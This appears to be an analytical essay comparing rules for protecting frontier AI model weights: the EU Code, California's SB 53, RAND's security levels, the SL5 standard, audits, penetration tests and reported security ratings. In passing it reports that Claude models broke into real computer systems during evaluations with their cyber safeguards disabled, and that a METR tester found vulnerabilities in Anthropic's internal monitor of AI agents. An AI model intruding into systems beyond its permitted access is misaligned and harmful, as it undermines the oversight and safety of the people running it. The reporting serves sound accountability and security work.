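The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure, but it gives little detail on how to do so. The details are in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote and which companies may choose to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign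 have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties by demanding information or recalling a model start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety and security chapter may also shape expectations of AI developers outside Europe.

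California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but lets developers choose their security measures. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for preventing people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The company must follow that framework, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers choose their measures, because the legislature's leaders agreed, before the governor signed it, to amendments that bring it close to the California law.

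A US export rule of January 2025, known as the AI diffusion rule, came closest to being both binding and specific. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful private models to most countries. Companies seeking to run approved data centres abroad would have had to meet listed conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff, including the government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Even in force, the rule would not have set requirements for how developers store weights in their own US data centres.

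### RAND's measures, level by level

RAND's benchmark for each security level is an estimate of the minimum a system needs. Many measures that a reader might consider strong appear at SL2, which is meant to stop only professional opportunists. At that level, the company keeps weights on servers and never on employees' laptops, stores encryption keys in a key management system, and sends weights only over encrypted channels. Employees log in with hardware security keys, and the company monitors copies of the weights across its network.

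| | Added at SL3 | Added at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with limits on output rate built into hardware | Storage on a completely isolated network |
| Transfer and use | No new measure (encryption in transit starts at SL2) | Confidential computing, when available | Strict limits on any outside connection to the isolated network |
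| Access | Approval by several people; software that lets users work with the weights but makes copying hard | Specialised hardware for every external interface | Supervision of everyone who enters; no way to recover a lost key |
| Personnel | Insider threat programme | Advanced insider programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
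| Testing | Attacks by an elite outside team that can see the code and plays the part of an insider | Repeated attempts to steal the weights, by hand and automatically | Active searches for zero-days |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

SL3 mainly reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. A researcher who needs to test a model seldom needs to read the weight file, so the company can give her a tool that runs the model and returns results. SL4 no longer relies on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so a cap on outgoing data, for example, has to be built into the hardware. SL5 keeps the weights offline except when the company is serving the model to users, and that exception is one reason RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

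The last row of the table is harder to check than it looks, because a company could report four layers in good faith and have only two. For example, device authorisation and network source policies both fail against a thief who takes over an approved laptop, so an assessor might count them as one layer against that attack.

Anthropic's published controls span several of these levels. Its hardware keys appear at SL2 and its two-party approval at SL3, while RAND first lists strict software allowlisting at SL4. Anthropic also caps outgoing data, which resembles another SL4 measure, though RAND calls for the cap to be in hardware. Yet SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and the ASL-3 protections don't cover sophisticated ones. A company can therefore have some SL4 measures without fully reaching SL3, so counting measures is a poor way to assign a level.

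RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Tools that let people query a model without being able to copy its weights would ease this disagreement, because a hundred people with that limited access pose less risk than ten who can copy the weights.

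### The EU Code's security measures

The Code requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also reflect what the company's models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The company then chooses measures that meet the goal. ALLAI (2025), an organisation that analyses AI policy, notes that the appropriate measures depend on the goal.

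This gives a company considerable influence over how strict its obligations are. Its security goal must cover insiders, but the Code doesn't specify how skilled or well placed they must be. Anthropic could argue that the ASL-3 protections meet this requirement because they address ordinary insiders. A regulator could answer that the insiders who matter most are those able to request access to the weights, and that the goal excludes all of them.

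The Code limits this freedom with an appendix of measures that apply whatever the goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises those for the weights of unreleased models, which the Code calls parameters. The developer must:

- keep a secure internal register of every device and location where it stores parameters
- prevent unauthorised copying to devices it does not manage
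- prevent unauthorised access to parameters in transport, at rest and in temporary storage
- restrict physical access to the data centres that hold them, and inspect those sites for unauthorised people and devices

The appendix specifies encryption of at least 256-bit strength for parameters in transport and at rest, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a small protected chip. It also includes confidential computing for parameters in use. Both items are qualified with "as appropriate", so the company has some room to argue that one does not suit a particular system.

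A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can also introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. It also means the duty to protect an old private model can end because another company publishes a more capable one.

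The register is probably the Code's most useful addition to the White House pledge, because an assessor can test it by searching for unlisted copies.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into something developers can build. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

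The draft is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a test. An overlay fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance for a particular purpose. The draft is unusually strict. In its own draft overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that a breach would have only a moderate impact, and it tells organisations to adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them. A company that reports using SP 800-53 therefore reveals very little unless it also says which controls it chose and how it filled in the blanks.

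The SL5 design has two nested zones. The outer zone is a network with no internet connection, where staff and AI agents do research. The inner zone consists of *weight enclaves*, which hold the protected models and the machines that train and run them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the company has tested and signed.

**Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10).** The NIST catalogue tells an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test whether it can, at a frequency of its own choosing. The overlay adds a physical cap on the data that leaves each enclave, low enough to make theft of the weights take unacceptably long. It gives no figure, because the right cap depends on the model's size. For the two-terabyte example file, a developer that wanted theft to take at least five years would set the cap at

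2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1,825 days ≈ 1.1 gigabytes a day.

That is about 275 million tokens at four bytes each. It would be plenty for several hundred researchers reading answers but might not be enough for many AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from each answer before it leaves the enclave. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

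**Dual authorisation, AC-3(2).** The catalogue requires two people to approve certain sensitive actions and lets the organisation decide which actions those are. The overlay emphasises actions involving the protected models or their encryption keys. At least one approver must be a "custodian" with the highest of five internal clearances, so two ordinary engineers can't approve each other's requests. The company can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a key between the approvers so that neither can use it alone.

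**Encryption in transit, SC-8(1).** Traffic between the company's sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that if one has a flaw, the other still protects the traffic. This would not help against the undisclosed weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December if both devices relied on the same vulnerable mathematics. Whole weight files exceed the enclave's cap, so the company has to move them on encrypted drives.

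The drive requirement could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, since the sites would normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which sites swap drives once a day. They list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a leading state.

The buildings must resemble those where governments handle secret intelligence. They have double doors that admit one person at a time, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding around the racks must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The company must put staff through private background checks modelled on government clearances and repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough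 by itself and suggest that it may need government help.

Version 0.1, the first draft, covers only some of the controls that SL5 needs. It concentrates on items that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because the Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 and wants a developer to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Current chips do not meet the standard, which requires the GPU to be able to protect itself. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GPU depends on the server's main processor to protect its memory.

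The network has no outside connection, so a company could not sell internet access to a protected model running inside it. The standard is mainly for a developer whose AI systems are close to automating AI research and which gains more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. It is of little use for a model already running in three cloud companies' data centres.

### Side by side

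The table compares the main texts. For RAND, it gives the level at which each measure first appears. The table omits the RAISE Act because its column would look much like California's.

| | White House pledge, 2023 | RAND's benchmarks, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 | California's SB 53 | SL5 standard, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Not mentioned | Best effort at SL1; managed keys from SL2 | Yes, as appropriate, with keys in a protected chip | Developer decides | Mostly left to existing government baselines; AI chips keep keys in protected hardware |
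| Encryption in transit | Not mentioned | From SL2 | Yes, as appropriate | Developer decides | Two devices from different suppliers; drives for whole models |
| Protection in use | Not mentioned | Confidential computing at SL4 | Confidential computing, as appropriate | Developer decides | AI chips that keep the server out of their memory |
| Number of copies | Not mentioned | Monitoring from SL2; central storage from SL3 | Register of all locations, but no maximum | Developer decides | Only in enclaves, but no maximum |
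| Insider access | Only people whose job requires it; detection programme | Approval by several people from SL3 | Only authorised people; background checks | Framework must cover insiders; developer decides how | Two approvers, one a cleared custodian |
| Named attacker | None | A different one for each level | Company chooses, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders | None | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
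| Independent test | None for weights | Outside reviews from SL2 | Outside reviews in some cases | None for weights specifically | Theft tests, but no outside tester specified |

None of the texts limits the number of copies of a model's weights, and even the SL5 standard allows a company to have as many enclaves as it can afford. This is understandable, because a model with many customers needs many copies, but limiting copies is one of the simplest ways to reduce the risk.

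The strictest text, by Thiergart and colleagues, is also weak on independent approval. A government facility for secret intelligence normally needs approval from an official outside the team that runs it, but this text assigns that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager.

### One unencrypted transfer

Suppose a developer is late in launching a model. To save time, an engineer copies its two-terabyte weights file to another data centre over a leased line without encrypting it. The file arrives without anyone intercepting it.

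It is unclear whether the company has broken the White House pledge. The company promised to work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" and could argue that a private line between two guarded buildings qualifies. Most security engineers would disagree, but the pledge does not appoint anyone to decide.

The transfer fails a measure that RAND's benchmarks include from SL2 upward, so the company does not meet the benchmark for SL2 or any higher level, however good its other defences are. But it has not broken a promise unless it had publicly claimed one of those levels. RAND accepts that a company may sometimes reach a level's goal by other means, but a leased line would be a weak substitute here because RAND's list of attacks includes tapping lines.

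A signatory of the EU Code has departed from a listed measure. It would need an alternative that protected the file equally well, and a deadline does not count as one, so the company has probably failed to follow the Code. It has not necessarily broken the AI Act, which requires *adequate* protection. The Commission might decide that one lapse in a well-run system does not make the whole system inadequate.

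In California, a company that sends model weights unencrypted could face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework if that framework promises encryption in transit. If the framework promises only "industry-leading security", the state would have a much harder case. A company's lawyer might therefore recommend the vaguer wording. A law that enforces a company's own promises can thus discourage precise ones, unless customers or investors reward them.

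The transfer breaks at least two requirements of the SL5 standard, because the traffic was not encrypted and the file was too large to leave the enclave over a network. A working cap on outbound data would have prevented the engineer's mistake, since the copy would have taken years. The other texts would prevent it only if she followed a rule.

### The case for fixed lists

Fixed lists of security measures make companies comparable. A customer or minister cannot rank four developers that each report "robust" security, but can see how they differ if each has to state whether it keeps a register of copies of its weights and who holds the master keys. RAND makes the related point that security teams that set their own requirements can reach very different ideas of what strong security takes, which is tolerable when only their own organisation's money is at risk but not when a theft would harm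 everyone else.

Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the market will not close this gap. A developer bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft could cause, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Heavy spending on security also puts it behind its competitors if they don't do the same. A common list of security measures that applied to every leading developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

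Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). She presumably knows the measures well, since RAND thanks her for contributing to its 2024 report. Her comment is an argument for binding rules, but a binding rule such as SB 53 need not make a company do more than it already does. To achieve what she wants, a legislature or regulator would also have to decide what additional measures to require.

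### The case for flexible standards

Lists of specified security measures go out of date. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing too immature for production and put it at SL4. Its overhead has since fallen, at least in a vendor's tests, so a benchmark written today might well include it at a lower level. The December 2026 warnings about cryptography are a more serious example. A connection can pass a check for "encryption in transit" while using a key-agreement method that the NSA wants replaced urgently.

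A company can also satisfy a list without becoming much safer. Two-party approval counts as present even if the second person approves every request without reading it. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs. Its interviews suggest how this might happen, since the experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which were most important. A company with 90% of the measures might lack the most important one, and no one could be sure which one that was.

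The strictest measures would also slow research. The SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so researchers who want to examine a protected model's internals must write their code elsewhere and have it tested and signed before running it. They must repeat this process for even a small change. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Mehta also notes that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the improvement of models.

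The EU Code tries to avoid these problems by combining a goal, a default list and the right to substitute other measures. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", a standard that rises without anyone rewriting the text. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the experts who led the drafting also say they want the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology changes. They assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few, a regulator could realistically examine each company's reasons for departing from the list.

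Flexibility makes compliance harder to check, because someone with enough expertise has to judge each substitution. A regulator can fairly easily confirm that a register exists. But it needs engineers as good as the company's to decide whether an unusual design protects weights as well as the standard one, and the company knows far more about its own systems.

RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones, so it makes sense to treat the two differently. Most of the measures at SL1 and SL2 are cheap, familiar and easy to test, so there is little reason to let frontier developers decide whether to encrypt weights in transit or keep track of copies. At SL4 and SL5, a detailed rule might force companies to spend heavily on the wrong things, so a goal with a named attacker and a demanding test makes more sense.

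Buildings and chips are an exception to this division, because a developer has to commit to them years before it needs them. The EU Code lets companies add security as their models become more capable, and Anthropic's policy also ties stronger protection to capability thresholds. This works for measures that a company can introduce in weeks, but not for a shielded data centre or a chip with new security features. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit behind the project, warns that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

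Nevo proposes preparing now and deciding later whether to use the results. The US government would spend tens of billions of dollars on secure hardware, test facilities and eventually a highly secure data centre. Companies could later adopt the results voluntarily, in return for incentives, or because a law required it. This would avoid slowing research before the danger is clear, but a developer would still need a reason to switch, and might keep delaying if a competitor were close behind.

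## How can an outsider check that weights are protected?

A customer or regulator can read that a developer requires two people to approve access to its weights, but cannot see whether staff follow the rule. To learn whether it works, an outsider needs to see the company's internal documents, its records or the systems themselves. More access gives better evidence, but it also gives thieves another target, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help them steal the weights.

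### Reading and asking

Reading what a company publishes requires no access and adds no risk beyond what the company has already accepted. Outsiders can learn what the company claims and how its claims change. For instance, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog showing that the company narrowed its insider standard in May 2025. The study that scored companies on their White House commitments relied entirely on published information, so it measured disclosure better than protection.

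A published claim may be wrong even if the company believes it. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the filters blocked nothing in the traffic from outside contractors who rate the models' answers. rud.is reports that there were about 50,000 contractors, and that nobody noticed the problem because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

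Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report during those eleven months, and in August it concluded that its earlier assessment of this risk had been too favourable. The gap did not involve weights, but nobody who read the February report could have detected it, and a similar gap in the controls on weight storage would be just as hard to see from outside. thezvi still found the August report reassuring on balance because Anthropic admitted so many mistakes, assuming it had not left out the worst ones.

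Members of Congress can also ask companies questions. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, gives an idea of what such letters obtain. It concerns incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. According to the letter, Anthropic said that the first incident took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Companies seldom volunteer how long they took to detect a problem, and the detection time for intrusions near weight storage would be very informative.

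Representative Ro Khanna has asked in a letter for data on attempted thefts. These numbers would be hard to compare unless every company counted the same way, since one might include each fraudulent email to an employee and another only intruders who got close to the weights. A high count could also mean that a company attracts more attackers or that it is better at noticing them. A letter alone can't force a company to answer, and outsiders can't use it to verify the answer.

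### Assessment from outside

An assessor without access to a company's internal systems can still look beyond its published claims by scanning its internet-facing computers for outdated software, searching criminal marketplaces for its employees' passwords, and interviewing current and former staff. These methods can reveal weaknesses, but they are a poor way to confirm that the weights are well protected, because the most important barriers, such as egress limits and the separation between networks, are inside the systems the assessor can't access.

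Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US government agencies, interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation described by The Washington Times (2024). It concluded that some of the assessments of security issues it encountered were "totally untethered to reality". The team would not say which problems belonged to which company, because that could have exposed its sources. Customers therefore could not use the findings to choose between developers, and no developer had to answer for a particular fault.

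Interviews also favour people who are willing to talk, who may be unhappier than their colleagues or know only one part of the company. They also carry some risk, since an assessor's notes may describe weaknesses the company has not yet fixed.

### Certification audits

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are the security audits that business customers most often ask for, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have them. These audits require more access than an outside assessment because the auditor inspects internal records.

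An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report. The company being audited describes a system and the controls it uses to meet general criteria, such as limiting access to authorised people. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them, assigns responsibility and reviews the results. The company has to say which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and justify leaving out the others. A certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits during that time.

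For weights, these audits can establish that an approval procedure exists, that sampled requests followed it, and that people who leave the company lose their accounts. This is better evidence than the company's own word, but neither audit tests whether the defences would stop a crime syndicate or a foreign intelligence service. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, so an audit of the service it sells to customers may leave out the research cluster that holds its newest weights.

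Sampling is another limit. Imagine that employees made 1,000 requests for access to weights in a year and that 20 of them went through without a second approval. An auditor who checks 25 requests has only about a 40% chance of finding even one of the 20:

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40.

An auditor who samples access requests won't find cases where someone reached the weights without making a request. The auditor also can't tell from a signed approval whether the second person read the request.

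A SOC 2 audit creates little danger to the weights, since auditors mostly see policies, account lists and logs and don't need access to the weights themselves. Companies usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public learns that the company passed but not which systems the auditors examined or what exceptions they found.

Illinois's SB 315 will add a legal audit requirement from 2028. How much the audits reveal about weight security will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check a company against its own published framework, they can catch a broken promise, but they will have little to test if the company promises only "appropriate" security.

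### Showing a reviewer the unredacted report

A company can let a few outsiders read material it withholds from the public. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, all the text it had removed from the public version. Anthropic asked METR and an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, to comment on whether the removals were appropriate.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy makes such reviews compulsory only if a Risk Report meets two conditions at once:

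- It covers a "highly capable" model, which means one that has crossed the policy's AI research threshold.
- It is "significantly redacted", which means that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The second condition applies if the chief executive, the board, the employee responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks it does. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Since April 2026, it has also been able to demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

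Anthropic could therefore redact everything it writes about weight security without triggering a compulsory review, as long as its models stayed below the AI research threshold. This gap is odd because weights are worth stealing well before a model can replace Anthropic's researchers. The Trust could close it by requesting a review, but thezvi reports that it had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should next time. METR commented on Anthropic's risk reporting later in the year. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

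When a full review takes place, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic may remove from the reviewer's copy only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, and whether the public redactions were justified. Reviewers can't reveal confidential details but may otherwise publish criticism.

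Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers are stricter about independence than about security expertise. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no family or romantic ties to anyone there. They must also have significant experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but Anthropic doesn't require expertise in network or physical security. It may divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so it could send the part on weights to a security specialist.

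A reviewer of this kind also gets a document, and perhaps answers to follow-up questions, but has no right to inspect the systems it describes. She might notice a gap between two controls, but she would probably not discover that one of them had been switched off for months.

Anthropic's own employees are better placed to notice that. The table shows who sees which version of a Risk Report under the current policy.

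| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The public version, with every redaction disclosed | Contradictions, and changes since the last edition |
| All staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions | Claims that don't match their daily work |
| At least 200 employees | The full text | The same, including in the most sensitive passages |
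| External reviewer, if there is one | The full text, apart from legal limits | Weak arguments and unjustified redactions |

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the full text. Anthropic reduced the requirement to at least 200 people because some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Having more readers makes it more likely that someone will expose a false statement, but it also increases the number of accounts a thief could take over to read about the weak points.

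### What the redactions hide

rud.is reports that Anthropic did not say which six of its ten weight security controls have redacted caveats. There are 210 ways to choose six items from ten, so a reader can't even tell which controls to worry about.

These caveats could matter very little or a great deal. The egress limit might apply at every site that holds weights, or only at the newest ones. Two-party approval might cover every account or exempt some automated programs. The public list shows that Anthropic uses each of the ten controls somewhere, but not whether all of them apply wherever there is a copy of the weights, or whether an attacker could find a route that lacks several of them.

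The list is also only a selection. In 2025, Anthropic said that its approach to weight security involved more than 100 controls. In the February report, Anthropic removed the whole appendix just before the one on weight security, including its title, so a reader can't tell whether it also concerns weight security.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep these caveats private, since disclosing that one site lacks an egress limit would help a thief choose a target. It also withheld the specific weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. Version 3.4 requires the company to say when it has redacted something, and the company aims to add a brief explanation.

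Some statements would help readers without helping thieves much. Anthropic could say, if true, that every site with current weights has an egress limit. An external reviewer could confirm that none of the hidden caveats changes the report's conclusion about theft. The policy already comes close to this, but only when there is a review, in which case the reviewer must say whether any redaction is material to their disagreements with the report.

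### Why the annual review covers procedure

Anthropic also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether the company followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The policy says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", but doesn't explain why.

This is probably because procedural questions have definite answers. A reviewer can check whether a Risk Report came out within six months of the last one, whether the chief executive approved it and whether at least 200 employees received the full text. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether weights are adequately protected. Anthropic's policy no longer lists the controls that its security must include, and the company acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk mitigation.

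Anthropic could pass the annual review with every approval in order even if its weights were poorly protected. A reviewer might look beyond the approvals because Anthropic also promises to report in its Risk Reports any noteworthy departures from the safeguards. Checking that promise would require comparing the ten listed controls with the real systems, but the policy doesn't say whether the promise counts as one of its main procedural commitments.

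### Attacks by invitation

In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. RAND's benchmarks call for an elite outside team at SL3 and above. If the team reaches the weights, it has proved that a route to them exists, however good the company's documents look.

A failed test attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. A team of five working for four weeks puts in 20 person-weeks. RAND's OC4 attacker, a leading state service on a standard operation, has 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is 260 times as much work. Those specialists may also bribe an employee or tap a cable, which a test contract would normally forbid. Even if five separate attacks of equal skill all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 45% per attack, because at that rate five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵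 ≈ 0.05).

Anthropic has given an outsider this sort of access to a different safeguard. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The exercise did not test weight storage, but it suggests that even one skilled outsider can find vulnerabilities in a few weeks that a company's own staff have missed.

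The testers need information about the systems they attack, and their final report may contain working routes to the weights. That report would be more useful to a thief than almost any other document in the company. The developer can at least avoid exposing the weights during the test by putting a two-terabyte file of random numbers behind the same controls and asking the testers to steal that instead. This also tests the limit on outbound data.

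A developer that works with an outside evaluator also depends on how well the evaluator secures its own systems. The break-ins that prompted Representative Casar's letter happened because a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for those evaluations, which tested what the models could do and did not involve access to the weights.

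### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, also backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess the models and the safeguards.

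An evaluator embedded at a company for months could learn things that no periodic report would include, such as how many exceptions to a control exist, how long they last, and whether the second person in a two-person approval ever refuses. She could also follow up when an answer doesn't make sense. However, the debate about embedded evaluators focuses mainly on what models can do and how fast companies should develop them. The evaluators' job would have to include weight security, and some of them would have to be security specialists.

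Embedding evaluators also creates new insiders. An evaluator with lasting access to systems that process weights would fit Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, and the ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could limit the danger by letting evaluators read settings and logs but not request the weights. Evaluators could also become less independent, because someone who works alongside a company's staff for a year may begin to see its compromises as they do.

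### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, could give outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. An auditor would read the serving software's source code to confirm that it cannot export the weights, then build the program and compare its hash with the hashes in fresh signed reports from the developer's machines. If they match, those machines started the software the auditor examined.

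An outsider would learn much more about a particular machine from attestation than from an interview or a sample of records, but would learn nothing about machines that send no report. A developer might prove that 10,000 servers run approved software while an old copy of the weights sits on an ordinary disk elsewhere, so attestation also requires a reliable register of copies. It depends on the security of the hardware too, and some attacks can extract the keys a chip uses to sign its reports.

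Frontier developers and their cloud partners are still working to make confidential computing practical at full scale, so outside checks that rely on it are mostly a future option. The auditor needs less access to people and buildings than a penetration tester, but she needs the serving code, and she or someone who steals it from her might find an exploitable flaw in it. A thief could also learn from a full set of attestation reports how many machines hold the model and what software they run.

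### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers who work for a state. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not independently verify the story.

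Most accounts of the story say that RAND wrote the scale but not who used it to rate the companies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. This is a secondary account on a small technology news site, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the ratings could be wrong in either direction, since an assessor without internal access may miss strong controls as well as serious gaps.

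The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied how the two companies protect themselves. She said the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* identifies her as now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. None of the accounts describes what she was able to inspect.

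An outsider can't tell from either company's published response how well its weights are protected, because a company at SL2 or SL4 could say the same things. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic called for more investment against advanced state-backed threats and described protecting the most powerful models as a national security matter that needs cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

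### How much the agreement proves

Anthropic's August report is broadly consistent with these ratings. In it, the company says its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-day exploits.

This puts Anthropic below SL4 on RAND's scale. It may also be slightly below SL3, because SL3 should stop insiders. The comparison isn't exact, since the two organisations define attackers differently and a company's defences might sometimes stop an attacker they were not designed for. But a careful reader of Anthropic's own documents would have placed the company roughly at or just below SL3.

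That similarity makes the agreement weaker evidence. An assessor without internal access has to rely heavily on what the company publishes, so the rating may partly repeat Anthropic's own statement. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that a company is below SL4, and that a source will report this 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One such report raises the probability to 75%. A second, independent report raises it to 90%, but if the second source merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 75%. The same reasoning applies to the two unnamed people, who may both have read the same assessment.

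Anthropic's own statement is the best evidence that it could not reliably stop a top intelligence service. Anthropic has full access to its systems, and a company that sells to governments and large businesses has little to gain by making its security sound worse than it is. It might want to encourage government help or avoid making a promise it could later break, but neither seems a strong enough reason to invent such a weakness.

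The evidence that either company fully reaches SL3 is much weaker. At this level a developer does have a reason to overstate its security, and the outsiders who rated it apparently could not examine the controls that would stop a criminal group or a disloyal employee. An SL3 rating also covers the whole organisation, so one badly protected copy of the weights could mean the rating is too high. To support the rating, somebody would have to test the defences with the resources of an SL3 attacker, including a budget of up to $1 million, which is small for a company whose training runs cost far more.

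OpenAI's rating is based almost entirely on the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgment. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop the most capable attackers implies that OpenAI can't, but Anthropic has no right to inspect OpenAI's systems, and RAND reportedly had no right to inspect Anthropic's.

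## Does the absence of a known theft show that security is adequate?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No theft from a frontier developer appears to have become public in the year since. In October 2026, however, intruders accessed some customers' unfinished models at Fireworks AI, a smaller company that runs models for other businesses.

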